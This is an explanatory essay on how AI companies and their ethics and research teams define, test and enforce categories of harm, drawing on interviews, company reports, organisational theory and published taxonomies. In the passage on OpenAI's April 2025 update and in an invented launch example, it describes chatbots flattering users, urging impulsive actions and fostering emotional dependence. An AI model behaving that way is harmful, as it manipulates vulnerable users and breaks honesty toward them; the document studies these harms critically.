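# How ethics offices and research teams in AI companies decide what counts as harm

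## What a harm taxonomy is and which teams work on it

A harm taxonomy is an organised list of kinds of harm, with definitions, that a company uses to decide what to test, forbid, measure or report. AI companies base their usage policy, the published rules on what customers may not do with a model, on one such list. They use others to guide red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, and the frontier safety framework, a public document on the catastrophic risks a company tracks and what it will do if a model becomes capable of causing them.

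The headings in harm taxonomies are fairly standard. Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, found that most lists cover discrimination and hate speech, hazardous information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from how people interact with machines, environmental and economic damage, and damage to institutions. There is much less agreement on what each heading covers. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks and found that people use the same word for different problems. "Privacy" may refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data, or to government surveillance. An outsider therefore learns little from a company's statement that it tests for privacy harm unless the company also publishes its definition.

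### From a word on a list to a blocked launch

Kennedy and Vargas Campos describe taxonomies as documentation that a safety programme needs, not as safety measures in themselves. Staff have to take a category through about seven steps before it can affect a product. They name it, define what it covers, and assign it a severity level. They build a test or a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to find instances. They set a threshold, the level of harm at which a rule requires action, and appoint an owner who answers for the category. Last, they attach a consequence at the launch review, where someone may approve, delay or block a release.

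OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a routine in which staff map the types of harm, start to measure them, check the definitions with outside experts, retrain the model and measure again. One category it covers is emotional reliance, which OpenAI defines as attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. The company uses "taxonomies" to mean detailed guides to sensitive conversations, with descriptions of good and bad replies. It also announced that emotional reliance would join suicide and self-harm in the standard safety tests for future models.

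The test appears in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the model's safety report. An automated grader, itself a language model, checks each reply against the company's policy. The August 2025 version of the model scored 0.507 on emotional reliance and the October version 0.976, where 1 would mean that every reply passed. Self-harm is scored separately. Neither document gives a pass mark or names an owner for the emotional reliance category. The category's definition also leaves room for judgement, since clinicians who rated replies as desirable or undesirable agreed with one another between 71% and 77% of the time.

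Setting pass marks is difficult elsewhere too. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. One had recommended fairness tests to engineers, who asked whether the threshold was 80% or 85%. Often there was no clear answer and no legal standard to borrow.

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a company preparing to release a chatbot has a category called "harm to vulnerable users" and will not launch a model that fails in more than 1% of test conversations. Testers run 10,000 conversations. In 40 of them, the chatbot encourages self-harm outright. In another 160, it more subtly fosters unhealthy dependence, for instance by telling a lonely user that friends will never understand them as well as it does.

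| Step (invented example) | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Harm to vulnerable users | Harm to vulnerable users |
| Definition | Encourages self-harm outright | Encourages self-harm outright, or fosters unhealthy dependence |
| Severity | High | High |
| Test | 40 failures in 10,000 | 40 + 160 = 200 failures in 10,000 |
| Threshold | 1% | 1% |
| Owner | Head of safety testing | Head of safety testing |
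| Consequence | 0.4%: launch | 2%: no launch |

The model, the conversations and the limit are the same in both columns. The definition settled the launch.

A team that persuades the company to count dependence as a harm can still fail to stop the chatbot's release. If the company gives dependence a lower severity and a separate limit of 2%, the 160 conversations come to 1.6% and the 40 come to 0.4%, so both are within their limits and the company releases the chatbot. The choice of test conversations matters as much, because it can make a 1% limit trivial or impossible to meet. OpenAI estimates that about 0.03% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. If the model mishandled every one of those, the failure rate across all messages would still be only 0.03%. On OpenAI's deliberately difficult test, the August model failed about 49% of the time.

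### The teams and what their companies reward

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed 17 people who dealt with ethics at large technology companies. Many struggled to say where ethics belonged in the hierarchy because so many departments already had a claim to it, including legal, policy, safety, content moderation, research and product design. These departments have different reasons to want a category of harm defined broadly or narrowly.

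The product team builds and launches the product, and its incentives are the best documented. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch, according to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025). A worker told Ali and colleagues that quarterly goals for revenue or monthly users will get in the way of doing a good job, however much people want to do one. Product managers also control the time and money that any extra test would need. Most of the ethics workers in that study found product staff friendly and willing, but the schedule was a problem because a broader category of harm looks like a delay to a team with a launch date.

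An ethics office is any unit responsible for principles, reviews or advice on the social effects of products, whatever its official name. Metcalf and colleagues explain that its staff "own" ethics in the corporate sense, meaning they oversee it across the organisation but are not solely responsible for it. At nearly every meeting of such staff that the three researchers attended, people were still discussing how to add some measure of ethics to annual personnel reviews, so that colleagues' careers would depend at least partly on their advice.

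Research teams study models and their effects, and publish or circulate their findings. Researchers benefit from showing harms that nobody has measured before, so research teams are a natural place for new categories to start. But business pressure can shape the questions they ask. An intern told Ali and colleagues that his team had to look for evidence that a platform would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by slowing users down. He saw no such concrete evidence while he was there.

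There is less evidence about legal, public policy, and trust and safety departments, so one has to infer their interests from the work they do. Lawyers try to limit liability, which can favour a broad definition of harm, because it may prevent a lawsuit, or a narrow one, because it leaves a shorter written record of harms the company knew about. Public policy staff deal with governments, and Metcalf and colleagues often heard people at industry events present ethics as self-regulation that would prevent government regulation. Trust and safety staff enforce rules on live products, so they need categories that a moderator or a classifier can apply consistently across thousands of cases.

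Ali and colleagues heard that executives set launch dates, in some cases to beat investors' expectations. One former ethics worker told them that sometimes no vice-president would speak up for a team that stood in the way of a launch. Executives answer to the board, and Metcalf and colleagues describe technology boards as made up mainly of investors, whose financial pressure often undermines people who want to put ethics first. One of their informants said that the commercial case for ethics at board level is that it never makes money but can save a lot.

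Several of these groups may approve the same document. *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* (Global News, 2025) describes Meta's internal standards for its chatbots, more than 200 pages long, which Reuters obtained that year. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, as had its chief ethicist. The standards permitted romantic conversation with children. After Reuters asked about those passages, Meta removed them and said they were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. An ethicist's approval does not show what the ethicist argued for, or whether anyone had the power to send the document back.

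### Four powers

Deciding what counts as harm involves four powers: to propose a category, to define it, to apply it to a particular case, and to block a launch because of the result. Different people can hold each power. In the invented company, a researcher might propose dependence as a harm, lawyers might write the definition, contractors might grade the 10,000 conversations, and only a vice-president might be able to block the launch.

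Researchers who propose categories of harm and testers who object to a release may both be unable to stop it, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025. The company released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its researchers already had projects on emotional reliance, but that work was not part of the release process. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while tests for hallucination and deception served mainly to track progress. Some expert testers said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. The company weighed this against good scores and the approval of a small group of users, and launched the update. It began withdrawing the update within days and promised to let behavioural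 problems block future releases even when the evidence was only qualitative.

A company can also change who makes decisions about harm without changing its list of harms. At Meta, human reviewers once had to approve product changes before launch. Internal documents that NPR obtained in 2025 described a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire, usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, and verifies for itself that it has met the requirements. Human review remains possible but is no longer the default. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, kept human expertise for novel and complex issues, and audited the automated decisions. The documents also showed that the company was considering automation for youth risk and AI safety, so whoever defines "low-risk" has a lot of influence over which decisions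 people still review.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers catastrophic risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight. A passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, responsible for every final decision to deploy. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. On its account, a person who can recommend a halt, request a delay or publish concerns still cannot stop anything, so the advisory group's role would not count as control.

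Companies sometimes block a model's release. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

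### How the teams spread

Most of these jobs date from after 2016. Metcalf and colleagues trace them to a run of public crises over the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's role in the 2016 American election and the Brexit referendum, racial bias in facial recognition and in software that courts use to assess defendants before trial, and tools for the battlefield and for immigration enforcement. Companies published principles and hired social scientists and engineers to work on fairness, transparency and accountability. Published taxonomies came a little later, and all but five of the 74 documents that Slattery and colleagues collected appeared after 2020.

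AI companies then widened their attention to include catastrophic risks. In December 2023 OpenAI (2023) issued the first version of its Preparedness Framework and set up a team dedicated to catastrophic risks. By May 2026 OpenAI (2026) had published another framework explaining how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI's October 2025 tests still covered older concerns such as hate, harassment and personal data, alongside emotional reliance, but several companies closed or moved the teams that had worked on the older concerns.

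### Ethics washing and capture

Critics use the term "ethics washing" when a company uses ethics work to improve its reputation without changing its decisions. For example, a company might publish principles and hire a well-known ethicist but run its launch reviews exactly as before. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), an interview study, found that companies often have more incentive to do this than to do substantive ethics work. It also warned against unduly punishing companies that report sincere but failed efforts. Ali and colleagues think ethics washing is too simple as a general explanation. In the companies they studied, ethics staff did get products changed, but unevenly and mostly through personal persuasion. Organisation theorists use a broader term, "decoupling", for any gap between policy and practice or between practice and result, whether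 or not anyone intends to deceive.

Capture happens when people or bodies meant to check a company come to favour that company's interests. It can happen without bad faith. One worker told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This tactic is sensible and seems to have worked, but an office that argues this way for years may end up raising only harms that also make a product worse. It may then overlook harms such as dependence on a chatbot, which could easily make a product more popular. Outside reviewers face similar pressure when a company pays them or controls their access.

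### Why the evidence is hard to get

Much of the information that would settle these questions is confidential. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews. Many who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four participants refused to be recorded. Two of the former Meta employees quoted by NPR asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, though others, including a former director of responsible innovation, gave their names. People who have left a company, or who are unhappy enough to take the risk, may well be over-represented among those who talk.

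Leaks provide some of the missing information. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called internal documents like Meta's chatbot standards some of the best documentation of how to expect these systems to behave, and regretted that companies keep them secret. But a leak shows one document at one moment, and the person who leaked it had a reason to do so. Meta declined to provide the revised standards, so outsiders can compare the old text only with the company's description of the new one.

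The rest comes largely from the companies themselves. OpenAI's account of the sycophancy episode is unusually frank, but it covers a failure the public had already noticed. Metcalf and colleagues observe that companies rarely speak of products they chose not to launch, which hides cases where an ethics office may have done its job. Statements about future control can be just as hard to assess. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) points out that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is considering human approval for certain decisions as AI agents take on more of its research, but has not said which ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a stricter standard for such statements. They treat a power to stop as only a claim until someone has used or tested it, and they would rather read a company's admission that it has not yet stopped anything than a description of its process.

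## What theories of organisations predict

Sociologists studied the gap between what organisations announce and what they do long before any company had an AI ethics office. Their theories are useful here because AI companies keep much of the evidence confidential. Each theory predicts what should appear in documents, interviews or release decisions. Some of these predictions conflict, so even partial evidence can favour one theory over another.

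### Decoupling

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why schools, hospitals and government agencies have elaborate formal structures that their staff often work around. They argued that these structures provide legitimacy. Laws, professions and public opinion define what a proper organisation has, such as a research department or a safety programme, and an organisation that adopts these features gains support and resources whether or not its work improves. But the adopted rules are too general to fit the specifics of daily work, so strict inspection would mostly create a public record of mismatches. Organisations therefore keep the formal structure but let daily work depart from it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

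Meyer and Rowan also described the symptoms: goals become vague, inspections become ceremonies, and managers delegate difficult matters to professionals and trust them. Organisations count activity instead of results. In their example, hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information about cure rates. None of this requires anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan thought the good faith holding such an organisation together was real, and that committed staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well.

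In an AI company, a decoupled harm category would have a name and a definition on a public page but no test, owner or consequence at the launch review. The company would publish how many experts it consulted but not how many releases it changed. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to control work more tightly when outsiders can easily judge the output. By the same reasoning, decoupling should be worse for harms that are hard to measure, such as dependence on a chatbot, than for harms a tester can count, such as slurs in a model's replies.

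In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argued that researchers had paid too much attention to policies that nobody follows. Demands for transparency make such policies embarrassing, so organisations increasingly follow their policies. Staff then carry out procedures faithfully, but nobody can tell whether the procedures achieve their purpose. Ali and colleagues consider AI ethics a good candidate for this problem, which they say is most likely when outcomes are hard to measure, when staff champion an outside cause, and when outside demands conflict.

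For example, the model's higher score on OpenAI's test for emotional reliance means that its replies to the test conversations improved. Researchers would have to study the chatbot's users to learn whether fewer of them came to depend on it.

Bromley and Powell expected organisations in this position to grow more complex internally, keep reforming themselves, and divert resources from their core goals. An AI company that fit this prediction would keep adding tests, committees and new versions of its framework. But a company that was learning quickly about a new technology would do the same, so the number of revisions is poor evidence either way, and evidence about what happens to users is much better.

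A gap between policy and practice is also weak evidence of motive. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (*Faking it or muddling through?*, 2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a firm responded without central coordination, some gaps were deliberate and others were unplanned.

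### Change by persuasion

Institutional entrepreneurship is one explanation for why organisations change despite being good at absorbing pressure. The sociologist Paul DiMaggio argued in 1988 that new institutions arise when organised people with sufficient resources see a chance to realise interests they value highly. Ali and colleagues apply this idea to ethics staff, who tend to lack sufficient resources and have to compensate by persuading colleagues and building coalitions.

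Much of the persuasion consists of what organisation scholars call theorization, which means identifying a specific failing in the organisation and justifying a remedy simply enough for other teams to copy it. For example, a researcher who wants a company to count dependence as a harm might show that the existing tests miss it and then offer a test that a product team can run. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, describe a related tactic called piggybacking, in which ethics staff add their questions to an existing review, such as the privacy review. The aim is to create a routine, because a favour from one friendly product manager covers only a single launch.

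This theory predicts that identifiable champions will bring new categories of harm into a taxonomy, first presenting them as matters of product quality or legal risk. It also predicts that categories that have not yet become routine will fade when their champions leave.

The history of corporate privacy work suggests that an ethics office could establish a routine procedure and still fail to change the product. Privacy staff won dedicated engineering teams, internal audits and senior posts. Yet the legal scholar Ari Waldman, whom Ahlawat and colleagues cite, argued that companies constrained these workers so tightly that their work ended up serving corporate surveillance.

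### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what happens when a law leaves its central term open. American civil rights law prohibited discrimination at work without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what the word meant and how to measure compliance (Talking About Organizations, *Organizations and Law*, podcast episode). Many set up internal grievance procedures. *The endogeneity of legal regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999) describes how employers and their professional advisers modelled these procedures on public courts, and how the courts then recognised the procedures as legitimate, bringing employers' own idea of compliance into the law. Judges at first mentioned the procedures only occasionally, later treated them as relevant, and in 1998 the US Supreme Court accepted them as part of an employer's defence in harassment cases.

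Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, calls the result symbolic compliance, meaning structures that look like obedience to a law but may do little for the people it protects. It is more likely when the law is ambiguous, when there are no clear measures of outcomes, and when intermediaries such as lawyers interpret the law for the organisation.

AI regulation appears to meet all three. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-expression research centre at Columbia University, the European Union's AI Act mostly leaves developers to evaluate the risks of their own systems, including many that it classes as high-risk. If Edelman's theory applies to AI, regulators will gradually accept a published framework and a list of harms as compliance, and official definitions of harm will come to resemble the companies' own.

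However, resemblance alone would not show who influenced whom. *Beyond Endogeneity* (2014) describes firms and regulators as constructing the meaning of open-ended rules together, so finding out which wording came first would require dated drafts from both sides.

### What a classification leaves out

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star study classifications of disease, race under apartheid and nursing work. They argue that every set of categories makes some things visible and others invisible. Nurses, for example, drew up a standard list of their tasks so that hospitals would record work that had gone unnoticed. The list brought recognition, but it also made nurses easier to monitor, and care that fitted no heading stayed out of the record.

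Harm taxonomies have the same property, and what they catch depends heavily on the unit they classify. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay criticises developers for concentrating on disallowed outputs even though users have reported mental health harms from chatbots and long conversations can weaken a model's safety training. A classifier that judges one reply at a time could pass every reply in a conversation that, as a whole, seriously harmed someone.

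This theory predicts that a company's harm figures and staffing will depend on which categories of harm it lists. Before a category exists, staff file complaints about that harm under "other" or a neighbouring category. Once the company adds the category, recorded cases jump, even if nothing has changed for users. OpenAI could estimate how many messages show signs of emotional attachment only once it had defined what to count. Reported harm may therefore rise suddenly because the company added a category, or be low because a category is narrow.

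### Structural secrecy

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of structural secrecy, in which an organisation's ordinary division of labour keeps people from knowing about a problem without anyone setting out to hide it, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The book is about the American space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986 after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. Specialised groups each understood part of the problem, and reports lost detail as they moved up the hierarchy. Over several years, engineers and managers had also come to accept damage to the seals as normal. Vaughan rejected the common explanation that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in the cold, but the most senior officials who approved the launch never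 heard about the argument.

The legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, quoted in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, similarly argues that the routines that make a regulated company efficient can filter out the information about risk that regulators want it to find.

After a harmful AI release, then, an investigator should find that several teams had accurate warnings but no decision-maker had seen them all. OpenAI's sycophantic update only partly fits this prediction. Better reporting might have brought the research on emotional reliance into the release process, but the people who approved the launch did so knowing about the testers' doubts.

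### The ethics-washing argument and Bietti's reply

The theories so far are compatible with everyone acting in good faith. Critics who speak of ethics washing usually accuse someone of bad faith, but the strongest version of their argument holds even if every ethicist in the company is sincere.

In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) argues that ethics has become the easy option for governments that are unwilling or unable to regulate. An ethical commitment gives an injured person nothing to enforce, but it lets a company present the matter as dealt with, which weakens the case for a law. Wagner describes a conference at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved and blamed the British government for a scandal in which the company had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis.

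He also criticises the European Commission for planning to base voluntary AI guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He argues that this would turn existing legal rights into aspirations, which the Commission might make binding only after enough companies had violated them.

Wagner does not think all ethics work is like this. He sets six minimum conditions for taking it seriously:

- It involves the people affected early and regularly.
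- Someone independent and external oversees it.
- The organisation explains why it took its decisions.
- It has a stable list of standards and can justify their selection.
- It does not replace fundamental or human rights.
- It states how its commitments relate to the law and what happens when the two conflict.

An outsider can check most of these predictions against a company's published taxonomy. The accusation depends on whether the ethics work changed any decisions, which is harder to check. If the accusation is correct, companies will announce ethics initiatives when they face the threat of regulation and go on making the decisions they would have made anyway.

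The public language of AI companies is limited evidence of how they decide what counts as harm. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, examined 424 articles on OpenAI's website and found some form of the word "ethics" in only 16. In 2024 the articles used it seven times, against 687 uses of "safe" or "safety". Wilfley and colleagues see a narrowing of the company's public language and discuss it alongside ethics washing. But OpenAI rarely uses the word "ethics", so the charge would have to be that it uses "safety" to appear more ethical than it is. Word counts cannot establish that, because a company can test for racial bias under the heading of safety.

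In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) replies to critics who dismiss ethics altogether. She calls this dismissal "ethics bashing" and thinks it confuses moral philosophy with the boards and self-regulation schemes that companies label "ethics". Anyone who calls an ethics board a façade is already making a moral argument, and needs moral reasoning to make it well.

Her example, in the longer version of the article in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), is surveillance. Someone who objects to surveillance because it causes unintended harm to individuals may be satisfied with measures that reduce discriminatory effects, while someone who thinks it denies people equal respect may want to ban it almost entirely. Staff who write a harm taxonomy face this kind of choice, and framing the problem as "harm" already makes them more likely to choose the milder answer.

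Bietti defends moral inquiry, but she largely agrees with critics of technology companies' ethics offices. She argues in *Technology Ethics in Action* that in-house ethicists can review products within a business model but can hardly campaign for laws that would threaten it. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020, and she attributes the decision to political pressure after George Floyd's death rather than to the company's ethics process. This is only one case, and outsiders cannot easily know whether earlier work by IBM's staff contributed to the decision.

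Bietti also warns that even a sincere ethics body can do harm by drawing attention away from other problems. Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts who rule on disputed posts, leaves the company free to develop the algorithm that chooses what people see. She accepts that there are exceptions, but she wants policy change to begin mainly outside companies, with ethicists who do not depend on them for money.

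### The case for defining harm in-house

Somebody inside the company will define harm, whatever the critics say, because written rules don't cover every case. An engineer who adjusts a system to follow a new policy has to decide what the policy means. If the company employs no ethics staff, it leaves that decision to whoever works most directly on the code, often shortly before a launch.

Insiders can also see unreleased models, private conversations with users and failed experiments, which outsiders cannot. They may notice a harm before the product is released, while it is still easy to change. Some scholars discussed in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay think that making developers responsible for identifying risks is the only realistic strategy, because governments have so much less expertise and money. Ahlawat and colleagues criticise what companies achieve, but still call in-house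 work a critical first line while there is little concrete regulation or outside auditing.

One objection to relying on insiders is that their employer controls their jobs, their data and what they may say. Bietti notes that Apple barred its resident philosopher from public appearances and that Microsoft's AI ethics board did not disclose the reasons for its decisions. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay, drawing on research into self-regulation, adds that even sincere firms lack independence, represent few people beyond their economic stakeholders and have little expertise in moral questions. An engineer can understand why a model flatters its users and still not know how much flattery is too much.

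This objection seems much stronger against some parts of the in-house case than others. Employees who study an unreleased model are still the people most likely to discover what is wrong with it, whoever pays them. Their employment is a much better reason to doubt how the company defines harm, rates its severity, sets thresholds and decides whether to publish. Companies can share those tasks. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes how, in the fight against child sexual abuse material, they work with other institutions that have different expertise and more public legitimacy.

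The two sides also make different testable predictions about how companies treat profitable harms. Some harms cost a company money, for instance by exposing it to lawsuits, while others, such as dependence on a chatbot, may come with higher use. If defining harm in-house works as its defenders hope, staff should be able to get both kinds onto the company's list of harms and have both taken seriously at the launch review. If the employer's control matters more, the profitable kind should be left off the list or given little weight at the review.

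| Theory | Prediction | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupling of policy from practice | Published categories lack tests, owners or consequences, especially where harm is hard to measure | Release records in which even hard-to-measure categories regularly changed launches |
| Decoupling of practice from purpose | Staff run the tests faithfully, but nobody knows whether users are better off | Studies of users in which harm falls as test scores improve |
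| Institutional entrepreneurship | Champions bring in new categories, which fade if the champions leave too early | Most categories come from executives, or new ones survive their champions' departure |
| Symbolic compliance | Regulators accept a framework and a list of harms as compliance | Regulators impose their own definitions or judge companies by measured harm |
| Classification | Recorded cases and staff time follow the headings on the list | Staff counted and acted on a harm just as much before it had a heading |
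| Structural secrecy | Warnings are scattered, and no decision-maker has seen them all | Decision-makers had the full picture and launched anyway |
| Ethics washing | Ethics work leaves decisions as they would have been | Costly decisions that followed internal ethics advice without outside pressure |
| In-house definition | Insiders find harms first and get them onto the list even when they are profitable | Outsiders usually find them first, or only harms that hurt the business reach the list |

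## What published taxonomies and usage policies show

In their published taxonomies, research teams try to cover whatever could go wrong with a technology. Usage policies are narrower because a company has to be willing to enforce them against its own customers. Comparing the two shows which harms from the research become rules, and how their definitions change.

### Two taxonomies from Google's researchers

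Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, described 21 risks. All 23 contributors had a post at DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. They started in autumn 2020 and finished in summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. They collected risks from research on AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, and race and gender, as well as from civil society groups and news reports, and then added some from their own experience. The risks fall into six areas:

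- Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity, such as a model that assumes every family has a mother, a father and a child
- Information hazards, such as leaking private data or correctly guessing it
- Misinformation harms, such as bad medical or legal advice
- Malicious uses, such as personalised scams
- Human-computer interaction harms, such as trusting a chatbot too much because it seems human
- Automation, access and environmental harms, such as worse jobs for some workers

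Weidinger and colleagues marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated", so they could list a harm before anyone had documented a case. This let them include risks from chatbots, which few people used in 2021. They warned that users might rely too heavily on a human-like system and that such a system could exploit their trust. OpenAI did not add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests until 2025.

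The taxonomy was meant to inform companies' decisions and public debate, and to guide researchers working on remedies. It named and described each harm, but whoever adopted it had to choose tests and thresholds and decide who was responsible for each harm. According to the taxonomy, fixing one harm can worsen another. For example, measures against toxic language can make a model work less well for some social groups. A company could miss this effect if it scored each category separately.

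Weidinger and colleagues also left a lot out on purpose. They covered the operation of language models but not the working conditions of the people who label training data. They excluded risks that depended on capabilities several years away. Companies now cover those risks mostly in their frontier safety frameworks.

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, began with existing research instead. The team, most of them at Google, found 85 articles in a database of computing literature and another 125 sources through citations and organisations they knew. After discarding 38, they had 172. Two researchers recorded every description of harm, and the team grouped these descriptions into five types:

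- Representational harms, in which a system reinforces the low status of a social group
- Allocative harms, in which it withholds opportunities or resources from people in disadvantaged groups
- Quality-of-service harms, in which it works less well for some groups
- Interpersonal harms, in which technology damages relations between people, for example by enabling harassment
- Social system harms, such as misinformation and damage to the environment

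Shelby and colleagues designed their taxonomy for practitioners who knew little about harm and had to assess a product. They therefore used few headings and preferred terms that researchers already used. Where several descriptions overlapped, they often chose the most cited term as the heading. This makes the taxonomy easy to use, but favours harms with an established literature over harms that people have only begun to notice. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that they left out much of the work of community campaigners, that their sources mostly reflect European and North American views, and that a list can discourage its users from imagining harms it does not include.

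The same incident would fall under different categories in the two taxonomies. Suppose a bank's voice assistant misunderstands customers with a certain accent. Weidinger and colleagues would list this under discrimination, because the system performs worse for a social group. Shelby and colleagues would call it a quality-of-service harm, and also an allocative harm if those customers ended up without loans.

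Others now use both taxonomies mainly as starting points. Weidinger and colleagues revised theirs in 2022, and Slattery and colleagues used that version as the first draft of the classification in their AI Risk Repository. They chose it because it was among the most cited, covered the areas that other taxonomies had in common, and had already been updated several times. Their finished classification keeps similar areas and adds a seventh, for failures and dangerous behaviour of AI systems. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024) used the 2021 areas to sort the concerns language-technology researchers raised about their own work. *Not My Voice!* (2024) applied the approach to systems that generate speech, and noted that Shelby and colleagues had covered many of the same harms as the DeepMind team. Companies can also test models against a shared list from MLCommons, an industry consortium.

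### How allocation and representation became company rules

The distinction between allocative and representational harm is older than either taxonomy. Shelby and colleagues credit Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach with introducing allocative harms to machine learning researchers in 2017. At the time, most technical work on bias dealt with decisions such as who gets a loan or job. The four argued that a system can also do harm by how it portrays people, even if nobody loses a loan or job. A common example is an image search for "chief executive" that returns mostly men.

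Crawford and Wallach worked at Microsoft's research division, so the idea could easily reach the rest of the company. It shows clearly in the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rules for building AI products, made public in June 2022. The standard has three fairness goals. Systems should work about equally well for different demographic groups. They should minimise disparities between groups when they allocate resources or opportunities in areas such as finance, employment and housing. They should also minimise stereotyping, demeaning and erasing when they describe or depict people.

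The wording of Microsoft's standard is close to the research, but Microsoft changed the idea to make it usable. Researchers had described harm as part of a wider pattern of unequal power. Microsoft asked product teams to choose which groups to examine and look for differences between them, which an engineer can do before a launch. This method would miss harm to a group that nobody thought to examine.

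Microsoft's *Types of AI harm*, a page for teams that design its products, simplifies the idea further. It lists six kinds of output or behaviour: inaccurate, incomplete, biased, inappropriate or unsafe, non-transparent, and overreliance. "Biased" covers unfair assumptions about a person's identity, group or culture. The list has no separate heading for allocation and doesn't use the research terms. A product designer probably finds "biased" easier to understand than "representational harm". But the designer can't tell from that word that they should check whether a group is missing from the output altogether.

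The same page lists options to offer users who report a problem: "Output wasn't factual", "Incomplete output", "No sources provided", "Unsafe or problematic content", "Questionable sources" and "Other". There is no option for bias, although the guidance elsewhere tells teams to let users flag it, so reports of bias would fall under "Unsafe or problematic content" or "Other". Under the same guidance, a product that scores 0 or 1 on preventing overreliance fails its responsible AI assessment whatever its other scores. The page mentions no such rule for bias.

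Other companies' usage policies do cover allocation, but as rules on automated decisions. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from automating high-stakes actions in areas such as housing, employment and credit without human review. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has a similar rule for automated decisions that damage a person's rights. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the most detailed of the three, requires that a qualified person review the model's recommendation and have the authority to change it, and that the person affected be told that AI was involved.

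These rules protect individuals from automated mistakes, but the researchers were worried about groups. A lender could have a qualified person review every rejection and still reject one group far more often than another. Anthropic's policy also lets customers skip the review for certain favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim, which is sensible for the person who gets paid. But if the model approved one group's claims less readily, members of that group would wait longer for a reviewer, and the review requirement would not reveal the difference. Anthropic separately prohibits discriminatory practices. The OpenAI and Google policies contain no general ban on discrimination, though both require customers to obey the law, which often forbids it.

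Representational harm is harder to turn into a rule for customers. All three companies prohibit hateful conduct of some kind, but a company can't sensibly forbid customers to receive a stereotyped picture they didn't ask for. Erasure and stereotyping are faults of the model, so the company should test for them itself. Anthropic lists "representation and discrimination" among the societal impacts it studies, separately from the catastrophic risks in its compliance framework.

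### Counting what companies prohibit

The largest comparison of enforced lists is *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, by researchers at several American universities and AI safety companies. They collected 16 policies from nine AI developers and eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China. They read every line by hand instead of using language models, which might have invented categories. They recorded each specific risk a document named and merged it with similar risks from other documents. This produced 314 specific categories, which they grouped under 45 headings, then combined those into 16 broader headings and finally into four.

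| Broadest heading | Specific categories |
|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 38 |
| Content safety risks | 79 |
| Societal risks | 52 |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 145 |

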